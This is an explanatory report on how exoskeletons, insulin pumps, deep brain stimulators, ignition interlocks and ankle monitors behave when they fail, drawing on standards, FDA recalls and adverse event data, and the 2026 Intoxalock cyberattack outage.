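If the ReWalk exoskeleton loses all power, the user's weight turns the motors and the joints fold slowly, lowering the user into a sitting position. The company calls this a "graceful collapse". It needs no battery or software decision, so it doesn't rely on a faulty controller for a few more seconds. But the review points out that there will probably be no chair behind the user when it happens.

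When the power fails, the Indego and Ekso exoskeletons lock the knees and leave the hips free. A user who is standing can stay standing. A failure while one leg is swinging forward is dangerous because that knee locks while bent or in the air, and the user cannot place the foot properly.

| Response to power loss | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow folding of the joints (ReWalk) | There is a seat or a helper behind the user | The user ends up on the floor, or folds on a slope or stairs |
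| Locked knees and free hips (Indego, Ekso) | Both feet are on the ground | A knee locks in mid-swing and the user topples |

Neither locking nor damping the knees is best at every moment of a step. A device could in principle lock the knee of the leg carrying the weight and damp the other, but it would need to detect which leg that was when the power failed.

ReWalk has a second battery so that the user can reach a chair before the power runs out. The main battery lasts more than two hours of continuous walking. When it runs low, the device buzzes every ten seconds, and the second battery provides at least 15 more minutes. If the main computer fails, ReWalk switches to manual control, and if the remote control loses contact, the user or a helper can press buttons on the hip unit. The slow collapse is therefore a last resort. Opening a single emergency contactor placed after both batteries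 would remove all these options at once and leave only the collapse.

Indego also detects a fall in progress and adjusts the user's position to reduce the risk of injury. The review found no public details of how it does this or how quickly it responds, so it is hard to judge how well it works. All three devices require a trained person to stay beside the user. This person can hold the user upright or push a chair into place, and so may matter more than any of the automatic responses.

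### Injuries and adverse events

The FDA's *TPLC* database, which collects regulatory records for each type of device, lists 17 adverse event reports for powered leg exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. There were two each in 2021 and 2022, one in 2023, and six each in 2024 and 2025. The table shows the problems most relevant to stopping and injury. A report can list several problems, so the figures do not add up to 17.

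| Problem recorded | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Injury to the user** | |
| Bone fracture | 6 |
| Limb fracture | 2 |
| Hip fracture | 1 |
| No clinical signs or symptoms | 3 |
| **Fault in the device or its use** | |
| No device or use problem identified | 7 |
| Insufficient information | 4 |
| Battery problem | 2 |
| Fire | 2 |
| Device unstable | 1 |
| Device tipped over | 1 |

Between six and nine of the 17 reports involved a fracture, depending on how much the three fracture categories overlap. The most common entry under device problems is that no problem was identified, so the database cannot show how many of these people were hurt because a device stopped, failed to stop or did something else.

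Earlier reviews had identified fractures as a serious danger. The 2017 review found two cases. In one, a ReWalk user had a hairline fracture of the talus, a bone in the ankle, possibly because the device's joints did not line up with the user's. In the other, a user of the Rex exoskeleton broke bones in both legs during a supervised session. The manufacturer of Rex suggested that osteoporosis, a muscle spasm that shifted the legs out of position, and ankle braces that restricted movement had contributed. He, Eguren and colleagues (2018), in *Risk and adverse events related to lower-limb exoskeletons*, also concluded from the public reports that earlier literature had overlooked the risk of fractures. Both reviews searched public records, so they are not independent evidence of how common fractures are.

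Both injured users had spinal cord injuries and finished their sessions without noticing anything wrong. Later that day they noticed swelling or other changes in their legs, and X-rays the next day showed the fractures. An emergency button would not have helped, because nobody knew there was a reason to press it. People who cannot feel their legs need a device that measures the force on each joint and stops by itself when the force is too high. The 2017 review describes a proposal for pressure sensors that sound an alarm, but they were meant to prevent skin injuries, which were more common than fractures. In one ReWalk study, five of ten participants had at least mild skin damage.

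Clinical studies probably underestimate the number of falls, because researchers often attach participants to an overhead harness. The harness also makes almost any kind of stop safe, since a person whose exoskeleton goes limp will hang instead of falling. In a study of an Ekso prototype, the harness caught participants several times, sometimes because of mechanical or software errors. It is uncertain whether they would have fallen without it, because helpers might have given them more support. FDA considered falls serious enough to order the manufacturer of ReWalk to monitor them after the device went on sale, and sent the company a warning letter when it failed to do so. The company announced the monitoring study in August 2016.

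### The Atalante X recall

In April 2025 the French company Wandercraft began recalling its Atalante X, an exoskeleton that people use in rehabilitation centers without holding on to anything. The reason was that the exoskeleton could lose its balance sideways and make the patient fall, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025). The recall covered three devices, in Pennsylvania and New York.

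Wandercraft left the devices in use. It promised more training and further instructions by May 1, and told certified operators to keep at least one hand on the exoskeleton's handles throughout every session until then. The FDA recorded the cause as "use error". That may be correct, but the interim remedy relies on a person to do part of the balancing. Cutting the power or locking the joints cannot make an exoskeleton safe once it is tipping sideways, so somebody has to be holding it.

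### Why the reports give no injury rate

FDA's database doesn't provide the two figures needed to calculate an injury rate for exoskeletons, the number of injuries and the amount of use. Manufacturers must report an adverse event within 30 days of learning about it, but they may never learn about it if a home user or a busy clinic doesn't tell them. The database also doesn't record how many exoskeletons are in use or for how many hours.

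If R is the number of reports in a year, f the fraction of events that anyone reports, and N the number of devices in use, then

events per device per year = R / (f × N).

The database has six exoskeleton reports from 2025. If 1,000 exoskeletons were in use and people reported every event, the rate would be 6 events per 1,000 devices. If 500 were in use and people reported one event in ten, the rate would be 120 per 1,000, or 20 times as high. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and readers can't rule out either one using the database.

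The rise from one report in 2023 to six in 2024 is equally hard to interpret. Exoskeletons may have become more dangerous, more people may have used them, or clinics may have become better at reporting. A manufacturer could settle much of this by publishing hours of use and steps taken alongside every fall and fracture, since the devices' computers can count hours and steps.

### What ISO 10218 requires of stops

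The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes both emergency and protective stops mandatory. It also grades how reliably each has to work, using performance levels (PL) that run from a, the least demanding, to e. IBF Solutions lists these default levels, with the equivalent safety integrity level (SIL), a similar scale that runs from 1 to 4:

| Function | Required result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
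| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves no faster than 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has a lower requirement than the protective stop, probably because the protective stop keeps people safe every day, while the emergency stop is a backup for when something else has already gone wrong. Designers can choose a different level if they do a more thorough risk assessment. Universal Robots has both of its stop functions certified at PL d.

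The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every safety function. The new edition is more specific. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the part covering the robot itself now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few. These include limits on a robot's stopping time and distance. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard have lower requirements, usually PL b.

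ISO 10218 assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult and that the public stays away. It excludes medical robots, aids for people with physical impairments, and robots that lift or carry people. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it to show that an exoskeleton stops safely.

### Which standard covers an exoskeleton

Non-medical exoskeletons come under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. It calls a robot that assists a person's movements a physical assistant robot, and NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the "restraint type" is fastened to the person during use. The standard, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), has separate clauses on stopping, stability control, and limiting speed and force. Covering both stopping and stability is important for an exoskeleton, because a stop that meets one set of requirements could violate the other. When ISO published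 the standard, it warned that there were no complete, internationally recognized data on how much impact causes pain or injury.

The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, when the final draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting approval. The draft extends the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use and adds material on functional safety, but still excludes medical applications.

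ReWalk and other exoskeletons that help patients move come under a different standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), which covers robots for rehabilitation and for compensating for impaired movement. Which standard applies depends on the device's intended use. A back exoskeleton sold to warehouse workers would come under ISO 13482, but the same hardware sold to rehabilitate patients would come under the medical standard. The manufacturer would also have to reconsider the emergency stop, since the patient might be unable to stand when the motors lost power.

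## Fallback modes in devices that dose or stimulate automatically

An insulin system or a brain stimulator can lose its automatic control while the patient still depends on the insulin or stimulation. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the device will deliver in its fallback mode, the mode it enters when it loses that control.

The term "fallback mode" comes from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for medical devices that automatically control something measured in the patient, such as blood glucose. FDA also uses it in its 2023 guidance on such devices. Both apply it to the mode or state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. The device may keep delivering treatment in that mode.

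The definition depends on the device detecting the fault. If a sensor gives a wrong but plausible reading, the device stays in automatic mode and doses based on it. The definition also doesn't specify what the device should do in fallback. A pump could give a fixed dose, repeat its last dose, stop, or wait for instructions, and the manufacturer has to work out which of these is the safe state.

The standard doesn't cover every device that reacts to a patient. The IEC's final draft of its 2020 amendment gives the example of a machine that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls. That machine is only a safety interlock. If it also restarts the infusion when oxygen recovers, it is a closed-loop controller and the standard applies. The distinction makes sense because a false reading can then make the machine give the drug, not just withhold it.

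### The safety features FDA recommends

FDA's guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law. To detect faults, FDA suggests that some devices monitor both the sensor and the actuator, so that the system can switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that FDA added calibration drift to its list of sensor risks at GE's request and sensor failure at Medtronic's. Drift is harder to detect than failure because a drifting sensor keeps sending believable numbers, while a failed one may send nothing.

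Communication faults need their own checks, because a normal-looking reading that is ten minutes old may be as dangerous as no reading. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of controllers for drugs that raise blood pressure, lists synchronized timestamps, consistent units and acknowledged messages among the things these controllers depend on.

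Entrance criteria are the information a device needs about the patient and itself before automatic control begins. For an insulin system, they might include a recent glucose reading and the doses given in the past few hours. FDA defines exit criteria as the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends. The user needs to know how much drug the device has delivered, how the patient's readings have changed, why the mode ended and how to fix the problem.

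FDA also wants the device to prompt the user for any doses given by hand before it resumes automatic control. Suppose a wearer injects 3 units with an insulin pen while the sensor is down. If the system has no record of that dose, it may deliver another 3 units for the same high glucose.

The recommended limits cover the highest and lowest delivery, how fast delivery can change, how far the controlled measurement may overshoot its target, and the total delivered over time. The total should include any drug the body has not yet responded to. A cap on the rate alone would not limit the total, since a pump limited to 3 units an hour can still deliver 12 units in four hours. Some limits come from physiology. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, roughly the level in air.

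Alarms are harder to design for automatic devices, because good control can hide a patient's deterioration. If the controller keeps raising the drug dose to offset a drop in blood pressure, the reading stays normal and no alarm sounds. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past delivery, and warning the user when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

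The IEC draft requires a means of logging the target, the controller's output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. FDA suggests also logging every change of mode, every user input and the number of times a clinician intervened. Recording both the command and the patient's response gives investigators a better chance of telling whether the controller gave a bad command or the pump failed to carry out a good one.

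A device in fallback should not impede a user who wants to take over. FDA asks manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to verify that users can perform the tasks the fallback mode requires. A pump that the wearer can control only by phone would fail this test if losing the phone ended automatic control.

### Learned controllers

FDA states that the guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It refers manufacturers to its Q-Submission process, where they can discuss a design and test plan with the agency before applying to market the device. FDA still asks them to describe a learned controller's architecture and training, how they split the data between training and testing, and how well the data represent the intended patients.

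IEC 60601-1-10 explicitly includes neural networks in its scope, so a manufacturer following the standard must specify a fallback mode for a learned controller too. It is difficult to know when to switch to that mode, because a network can dose badly on an unfamiliar pattern of readings when no part is broken, and the sensor and pump can both pass their checks. Designers can add a separate safety filter to limit such doses, but the filter must not rely on the network to detect its own errors.

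### A lost glucose sensor

Suppose an insulin system loses its glucose sensor after a meal, while it is delivering 2.4 units an hour. The wearer's programmed background rate is 0.9 units an hour, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL. All these figures are illustrative. If the system holds its last rate for two hours, the extra fall in glucose compared with the background rate is

(2.4 − 0.9) units per hour × 2 hours × 50 mg/dL per unit = 150 mg/dL.

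| Response to the lost sensor | Insulin over two hours | Eventual glucose compared with the background rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last rate | 4.8 units | 150 mg/dL lower |
| Return to the background rate | 1.8 units | No difference |
| Stop delivery | 0 units | 90 mg/dL higher |

The full effect takes more than two hours to appear. If her glucose would have settled at 180 mg/dL on the background rate, holding the last rate would lower it to 30 mg/dL, far below the 70 mg/dL threshold for low glucose. The controller set the dose at 2.4 units because her glucose was rising, and without the sensor it cannot detect when the rise has ended.

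Ketones can build up if delivery stays stopped, though stopping looks safer for the first two hours. The usual compromise is the background rate, which needs no sensor and which a clinician has set to keep her glucose roughly steady between meals. Her glucose will probably run high, because part of the 2.4 units was covering the meal, but she can check it with a finger-prick test and give a correction dose.

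The system can wait briefly before switching to its fallback mode when a reading goes missing. In this example, holding the last rate adds 75 mg/dL of error per hour, or about 6 mg/dL for one missed five-minute reading. If the designer will tolerate an error of 25 mg/dL, the system can wait 20 minutes for the signal to return.

The background rate can be too high if the controller was giving less than that when the sensor failed. If it had suspended insulin because glucose was falling, an hour at 0.9 units would lower glucose by another 45 mg/dL. A better rule would use the lower of the last rate and the background rate for a short time, then return to the background rate so that the wearer isn't left without insulin.

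The programmed rate can also be out of date, and people may not notice while automatic control is compensating. If the wearer now needs 1.4 units of insulin an hour and falls back to 0.9 for an eight-hour night, she ends up 4 units short, equivalent to a 200 mg/dL rise in glucose. Clinicians therefore need to keep reviewing the programmed rate, even though it may rarely be used.

If a blocked tube, a leak or a flat battery stops insulin from reaching the body, no programmed rate will help. The person then needs insulin by another route, usually an injection.

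### What trials of insulin systems recorded

Researchers often report the share of time a system spends in automatic mode. *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults* describes a 12-month follow-up that tracked this share as an exploratory outcome, with no hypothesis set in advance. The share helps show whether people keep using the automation, but it is a poor measure of how fallback works. Someone who spends 95% of the day in automatic mode is out of it for 72 minutes, which could be one planned sensor change in the afternoon or a dozen dropouts during the night. Counting the exits and recording their causes and times would distinguish these cases.

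Serious events are rare in these trials, which makes their rates hard to compare. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 cases of severe low glucose per 100 patient-years with Medtronic's MiniMed 670G or 770G. The automated groups included 129 people for six months, so that rate represents about one case. The trial was much more informative about ordinary glucose control. Among people who started with good average glucose, time below 70 mg/dL was 4.8 percentage points lower with automation than with injections.

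The evidence on ketoacidosis is less reassuring. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled six trials with 519 participants and found seven cases with automated systems and one in the control groups. It reports a rate ratio of 2.24 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42), but that interval looks too narrow for eight cases. By the usual approximation, a seven-to-one split leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of about eight in either direction, so the trials are compatible with a large increase or none.

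*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found that researchers consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets (the tubing and cannula that carry insulin under the skin) or to people not using the system as directed, not to the algorithm. A child with a blocked cannula gets no insulin even if the dosing software works properly, so the fallback has to cover that case as well. In one trial cited by the review, 60% of very young children on automated systems had some kind of adverse event, compared with 32% on standard care.

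Hospital records cover more years than a trial but are also incomplete. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* examined ten years of admissions to a Norwegian hospital. Patients were using a pump in 83 admissions, and doctors attributed 24 of those to pump failure, including three with automated systems. Forgotten or omitted insulin caused 91 admissions overall. Six admissions involved an automated system, but we cannot tell whether that number is low without knowing how many people in the area used one.

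### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers current at a constant setting. Adaptive stimulation records beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen as Parkinson's symptoms worsen, through the implanted electrodes and adjusts the current to match. A single-threshold system responds quickly when beta activity crosses one level, while a dual-threshold system raises stimulation above an upper level and reduces it below a lower one.

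Continuous stimulation is an obvious fallback because it needs no brain signal and most patients have already used it. It also avoids the severe withdrawal that can follow a complete loss of stimulation. The FDA notes that parts of its guidance may apply to implanted stimulators, but that long-term use may raise issues the guidance doesn't address.

Limits on the current can protect the patient even when the device doesn't detect a fault. *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* followed one patient whose stimulation on the left side of the brain was set to 3.4 milliamps in continuous mode and ranged from 2.6 to 3.9 in adaptive mode. Within those limits, a false signal could make the stimulation too weak or too strong, but could not switch it off. Technical and usability problems left 45 days of the 11-month follow-up without data. The missing recordings don't show that treatment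 stopped, but they would make a fault harder to investigate.

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports that programming a commercial dual-threshold system for eight patients involved dealing with "artifact-related maladaptation", in which the device responds to electrical interference as if it were brain activity. An undetected artifact wouldn't trigger a fallback mode, because the device would still appear to be working. The patients tried adaptive and non-adaptive stimulation at home for two weeks each. Their overall well-being was better with adaptive stimulation, and six of the eight chose to keep it. The patients knew which kind they were receiving, so expectation may have influenced both results.

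The largest home trial so far is ADAPT-PD. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that 68 people already using continuous stimulation enrolled, 30 joined a blinded comparison of the two adaptive modes, and 40 entered a follow-up of about ten months. The trial's main outcome, according to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, was the proportion of patients whose hours of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements were similar on adaptive and continuous stimulation. The researchers also recorded adverse events related to stimulation. Such a trial can show that adaptive stimulation works for people who tolerate it, but following 40 patients for ten months gives only about 33 patient-years, too few to find rare failures. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*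 (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also describes long-term home research as limited.

### Recalls between 2024 and 2026

Recalls provide better evidence of rare failures than trials because they cover far more people. In 2024 an update to a phone app stopped some insulin pumps. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the app kept crashing and the phone kept restarting it. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the t:slim X2 pump's battery and could shut the pump down. The cause was a software bug, but an attacker might drain a battery in the same way.

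The recall covered 85,863 devices, with 224 reported injuries, or about 2.6 per 1,000 devices. Tandem released a corrected app in March, but some pumps still lost power early, and it released another version in August. In the meantime, it asked wearers to make sure the pump was at or near full charge before going to sleep.

The Omnipod, the insulin pump worn directly on the skin, had a mechanical fault. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports that some pods had a small tear in the tube just above the skin, and that about 7 million pods came from the affected lots. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* places the recall in the most serious class. Webull, a share-trading platform, reported FDA's warning that people using automatic mode should not rely solely on the device's alerts, because insulin could leak without triggering one. The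 controller could detect rising glucose and direct the pump to deliver more insulin, but it could not directly detect that some of the insulin was leaking onto the wearer's skin.

The largest injury count came from a fault in the safety mechanism. Some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that insulin stayed off until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. Tandem recalled certain pumps and issued new instructions for the rest.

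| Recall | What failed | Effect on insulin | Injuries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem t:connect app, 2024 | App crashes drained the pump's battery | The pump could shut down | 224 by April 15, 2024 |
| Omnipod pods, 2026 | A tube could tear | Part of the dose leaked out | 24 serious injuries by May 20, 2026 |
| Tandem Mobi, 2026 | The pump detected false blockages | Delivery stopped until the wearer responded | 1,248 serious injuries by October 28, 2026 |

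None of the three recalls had reported deaths. The counts don't show which product is most dangerous, because the number of people exposed and the length of exposure differ. All three faults interrupted insulin after the controller had calculated the dose, so returning to a background rate would not have solved the problem. In the Mobi recall, the response to a supposed fault stopped the insulin.

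Two smaller recalls involved similar weaknesses. PlainRecalls, a site that republishes recall records, lists 577 MiniMed 780G pumps whose processors could lose synchronization and trigger an error that suspended insulin delivery. In *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), MiniMed told users to stop using some MiniMed Flex pumps because it had not fully tested them. Possible faults included lost sensor connections, poorer detection of blockages, and quiet or silent alarms. By August 20, the company had received three complaints about pumps that would not turn on, and no reports of harm.

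### Whether anyone can answer the alarm

A fallback mode that waits for a person works only if that person notices, understands and can act. If a false alarm suspends a Mobi wearer's insulin at midnight and she sleeps through it until 7 a.m., she has had no insulin for seven hours, longer than the four to six hours in which ketones can develop. Low glucose can leave a wearer too confused to follow instructions even if she is awake. A young child needs a caregiver in either case.

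People may also trust the device when they shouldn't, which is why the FDA warns about automation bias and complacency. A wearer who feels shaky but accepts a normal reading from a drifting sensor shows automation bias, while one who no longer looks at the reading is complacent. A prompt to do a finger-prick test could help the first wearer, but the second may ignore the prompt too.

False alarms encourage people to ignore real ones. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* tested software that detects failed infusion sets from glucose readings. In data from ten sets used with automated systems, the software detected both failures and raised 0.32 false alarms per day. If each set lasted three days, the wearers would have had about ten false alarms and two real ones.

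Even an alert wearer may have forgotten what to do. In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, clinicians in England worried that people would lose the skills needed for daily injections. One doctor pointed out that a user might have to return to older technology, or none, when something went wrong. These were expectations from interviews, not measurements of lost skill. Someone who has let software choose her insulin doses for two years may struggle to calculate one at 3 a.m., so clinics could have wearers practice a day without automation and check that their insulin pens have not expired.

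Designers can also reduce what the wearer has to do during a fallback. An unanswered alarm could grow louder and then alert a relative's phone. For a suspected blockage, the pump could try a small dose after a few minutes and resume delivery if the line seemed clear. That would help with false alarms. But if the blockage were real, insulin from repeated attempts could build up in the tube and then be released all at once, so the pump would need a strict limit on retries.

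## Ignition interlocks, ankle monitors and locks that must resist the wearer

Unlike most people who wear an insulin pump, someone under a court order may want the device to fail, so its designer has to treat the wearer as a possible attacker. Yet the device must also release or spare that person in a fire, in a medical emergency or when it breaks. These demands conflict because the wearer can often fake the condition that triggers a release. If an ignition interlock let the car start whenever the interlock lost power, drivers would cut its power wire to bypass it.

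Court-ordered devices must resist the people they constrain, so they are often fail-secure, meaning they stay locked when they fail. How dangerous this is depends on what they lock. A driver whose car won't start can get out and walk, but a lock on a room or on the body can keep someone in danger.

### How a missed calibration locks the car

An interlock repeats its breath test during the drive, and its alcohol sensor needs regular calibration to stay accurate. Intoxalock's *All About Ignition Interlock Device Calibration* gives an interval of 30 to 120 days, depending on the state. The device counts down to the due date. A driver who misses it faces a service lockout and can't start the car, even when sober, until an authorized center services the device.

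The deadline serves supervision as well as accuracy, because the visit also lets a technician download the record of breath tests. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, treats the two separately. Its *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013) require a device to hold its calibration for at least 37 days, and manufacturers can demonstrate up to 187. States choose how often drivers must come in, and may shorten the interval for drivers they want to watch closely. A device that locks the car after 30 days may therefore still be accurate.

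A missed visit has to have consequences, or drivers could escape supervision by staying away. But the interlock cannot distinguish a driver who did not come from one who came and found the service center's equipment not working.

### The Intoxalock outage of March 2026

Intoxalock is the trade name of Consumer Safety Technology, an Iowa company. After a cyberattack on March 14, 2026, its interlocks kept testing breath as usual. According to the company, installation of new devices stopped, as did calibration, which needs a connection to its servers.

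Landes's *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S.* includes a company statement that two groups of drivers were affected. Some were due for calibration on or after March 14. Others were in lockout for another reason, such as a failed breath test, and needed a calibration to end it.

The company called the stoppage a "precautionary pause", which suggests that it took some systems offline itself. 97X's *Intoxalock resumes calibrations, installations after cyberattack* relayed a television report that hackers were overloading the servers, which could also be true.

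Intoxalock (2026) kept a dated log of the incident on its status page. The company announced the incident on March 15. Its first measure to keep cars running came on March 18, when service centers became able to extend a device's due date by 10 days. To allow this, Intoxalock had sent new software to the centers' calibration equipment and coordinated with state regulators. Drivers still had to bring the car in, so anyone whose car had already locked needed a tow, which Intoxalock promised to pay for. Calibrations resumed on the evening of March 22, eight days after the attack.

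Some drivers could not get the extension. On March 19, DysruptionHub's *Iowa-based Intoxalock cyberattack disrupts calibration service for interlock users* (2026) listed exceptions for Arkansas, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington, and for a newer model of the device in Pennsylvania. 97X listed Maine and Tennessee instead of Arkansas and Michigan. The last version of the status page excluded only Michigan and Washington, and listed a March 24 deadline for Tennessee drivers. Those who missed it risked having their interlock program extended or restarted.

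Drivers also risked legal consequences for missing a deadline they could not meet. The Oklahoma Board of Tests for Alcohol and Drug Influence told participants in its *Notice to IDAP Participants Regarding Intoxalock Ignition Interlock Service Disruption* (2026) that they remained bound by the program's rules. They had to contact the company and keep records of dates, device messages and attempts to get service, and the board would judge compliance case by case. In Washington, the agency that oversees interlocks cannot cancel a violation, according to Washington State Patrol's *Interlock Notice*. A driver could therefore need one organization to unlock the car and another to excuse the missed deadline.

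### How many drivers the outage stranded

Some reports confused the number of people who use Intoxalock with the number who couldn't drive. Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage* claims that roughly 150,000 drivers could not start their vehicles. The Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck* (2026) shows that this is the company's figure for all its daily users. The company said the affected drivers were not the majority but gave no number.

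A rough estimate is possible. If due dates are spread evenly over the calendar, the number of drivers who come due during an outage is

users × length of outage ÷ calibration interval.

| Calibration interval | Due in the four days before the extension | Due in all eight days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 60 days | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 120 days | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The middle column is probably the better guide to how many cars locked, since many drivers who came due later could get the extension in time. It may still be too high, because some drivers would have gone in early, but it leaves out drivers who needed a calibration after a failed breath test.

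Figures from Connecticut point toward the lower end. CT Mirror reports that Intoxalock had about 6,000 customers there and believed 7–10% of them, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration in the first week. Drivers there calibrate every 25 to 30 days, so the formula gives 23–28%. Either many drivers had calibrated early or the company's estimate was low.

Drivers suing Intoxalock say the attack affected "tens of thousands" of people (Kauffman, 2026, *Litigation grows against Iowa maker of ignition locks*). That figure could include people whose personal data the attackers took, as well as people who couldn't drive. Intoxalock told the court in July that it was still investigating how many customers were affected, and a judge paused the case until February 1, 2027.

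One plaintiff, Derrick Curry, alleges that his car shut off while he was driving down a city street, and that he lost his job two days later because he couldn't get to work. Stopping a car in traffic would be a much more dangerous fault for an interlock than an expired calibration. The company had not yet filed an answer to the claims.

### Depending on a remote server

Intoxalock's devices could measure alcohol without the internet, but they needed the company's servers to renew their permission to operate. A central server can confirm that a calibration took place, which makes it harder for a technician to sell false ones. The mistake was to penalize drivers when the server was unavailable.

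The March 18 remedy moved the decision to the service center. If the states had approved the software in advance and the centers had already installed it, most drivers due that week would have needed only their ordinary visit. The power to extend a deadline offline also needs limits, such as one extension per device and a record that uploads when the server returns. Without them, a corrupt technician could let a driver avoid supervision for months.

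### Ankle monitors that go silent

When an ankle monitor loses contact with its server, the wearer can still move around, and the harm depends on how officials interpret the missing signal. On May 9, 2019, a software update cut the Dutch police off from hundreds of monitors. The fault lasted hours, but officers arrested some wearers as a precaution, according to Engadget's *Botched update crashes hundreds of Netherlands police ankle monitors* (2019). A mobile network failure had disconnected 450 monitors the previous August.

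IEEE Spectrum's *Electronic Monitoring of US Offenders Goes Dark for 12 Hours* describes an older American outage, which began when BI Incorporated's database reached its limit of about 2.1 billion records. The devices on some 16,000 people kept transmitting, but the agencies supervising them could not see the data. Monitoring can also stop without any technical fault. The law firm Ted Law reports that about 144 defendants in South Carolina went without proper monitoring in January 2026 after a supplier ended its contract with the local monitoring company.

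A monitoring center should record a gap in a device's signal as missing data, not as evidence of what the wearer did, and check how many other devices went silent at the same moment. Hundreds of simultaneous losses suggest a network fault, while a single loss near a victim's home may justify sending an officer at once.

False alerts make that judgment harder. Los Angeles County's probation department complained in 2013 that one in four of its GPS devices was faulty, with too many false alarms or bad batteries, according to Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms*. Associated Press' *Rise in ankle bracelets leaves gaps in monitoring* found that officials received so many alerts about curfews, lost signals and dead batteries that real violations went unchecked. Both reports are old, and devices may have improved since.

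More recent evidence from England and Wales shows that the people and records behind the device can fail too. The prison and probation service tags around 29,000 people, but thousands more who are required to wear a tag may not be actively monitored, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring system is not working as intended creating public protection risks*. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) forecasts a shortfall of 1,500 probation staff in September 2026. It also forecasts that the expansion of tagging and court bail will add 4,200 bail breaches a year that need a police response and end in custody, so a false alert can lead to someone being detained.

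### Taking a monitor off for medical care

Doctors sometimes need to remove an ankle monitor. An MRI scanner can pull on metal parts or heat them, a surgeon may need access to the leg, and a strap can restrict circulation if the leg swells after an injury. For a planned scan, the wearer can arrange removal with the supervising agency. In an emergency, hospital staff should cut the strap first and call the agency afterward.

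When a hospital cuts off a patient's ankle monitor, the patient bears the legal risk. Citizens for Juvenile Justice's *E-Carceration* (2025) notes that courts and other agencies in Massachusetts monitor about 3,800 people on a given day, and that these people cannot remove the device without further legal liability. A hospital should therefore record who cut the strap, when and why. The monitoring agency also needs a phone line that someone answers at night, or a patient with a swollen leg may put off going to hospital for fear of arrest.

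### AI that judges compliance

In June, Intoxalock (2026) announced the nationwide rollout of a service center app that it says uses AI for support and compliance. Error rates for software that judges compliance with interlocks or ankle monitors do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how often it would wrongly report a violation.

Even a low error rate could affect many people. LifeSafer, another interlock manufacturer, told NHTSA that drivers took between 500,000 and more than a million retests a day. If software reviewed 500,000 tests a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce 500 false accusations daily, and a person would have to check each one before it led to a penalty.

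The software would also inherit errors from the breath sensor. NHTSA's specifications allow no lockouts in 20 trials with alcohol-free samples. At 0.032 g/dL, well above the usual limit of 0.02, they allow one mistaken unlock in 20. A device that wrongly unlocked 10% of the time at that level would still pass a run of 20 trials with probability

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39.

Manufacturers have to pass more than one kind of test, so passing by luck is harder. But a single recorded pass or fail is still weaker evidence than it looks, especially near the limit.

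### What building exits and car doors require

A similar conflict arose in buildings long before connected devices, and building codes mostly resolve it in favor of letting people out. Shop owners want doors that stop thieves, but customers must be able to escape a fire. US codes generally require that people be able to open exit doors from inside without a key or special knowledge. Where the codes permit an electric lock on an exit, it commonly has to release when the fire alarm goes off or the power fails.

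A delayed-exit door is a compromise for places such as shops and dementia wards. When someone pushes the bar, an alarm sounds and the door opens after 15 seconds, or 30 if the authorities approve. A fire alarm or power failure cancels the delay. An employee walking at 1.6 meters per second can reach the door before it opens if they start within 24 meters of it. Prisons can't use these doors, so codes allow them to lock people in but require staff who can let them out.

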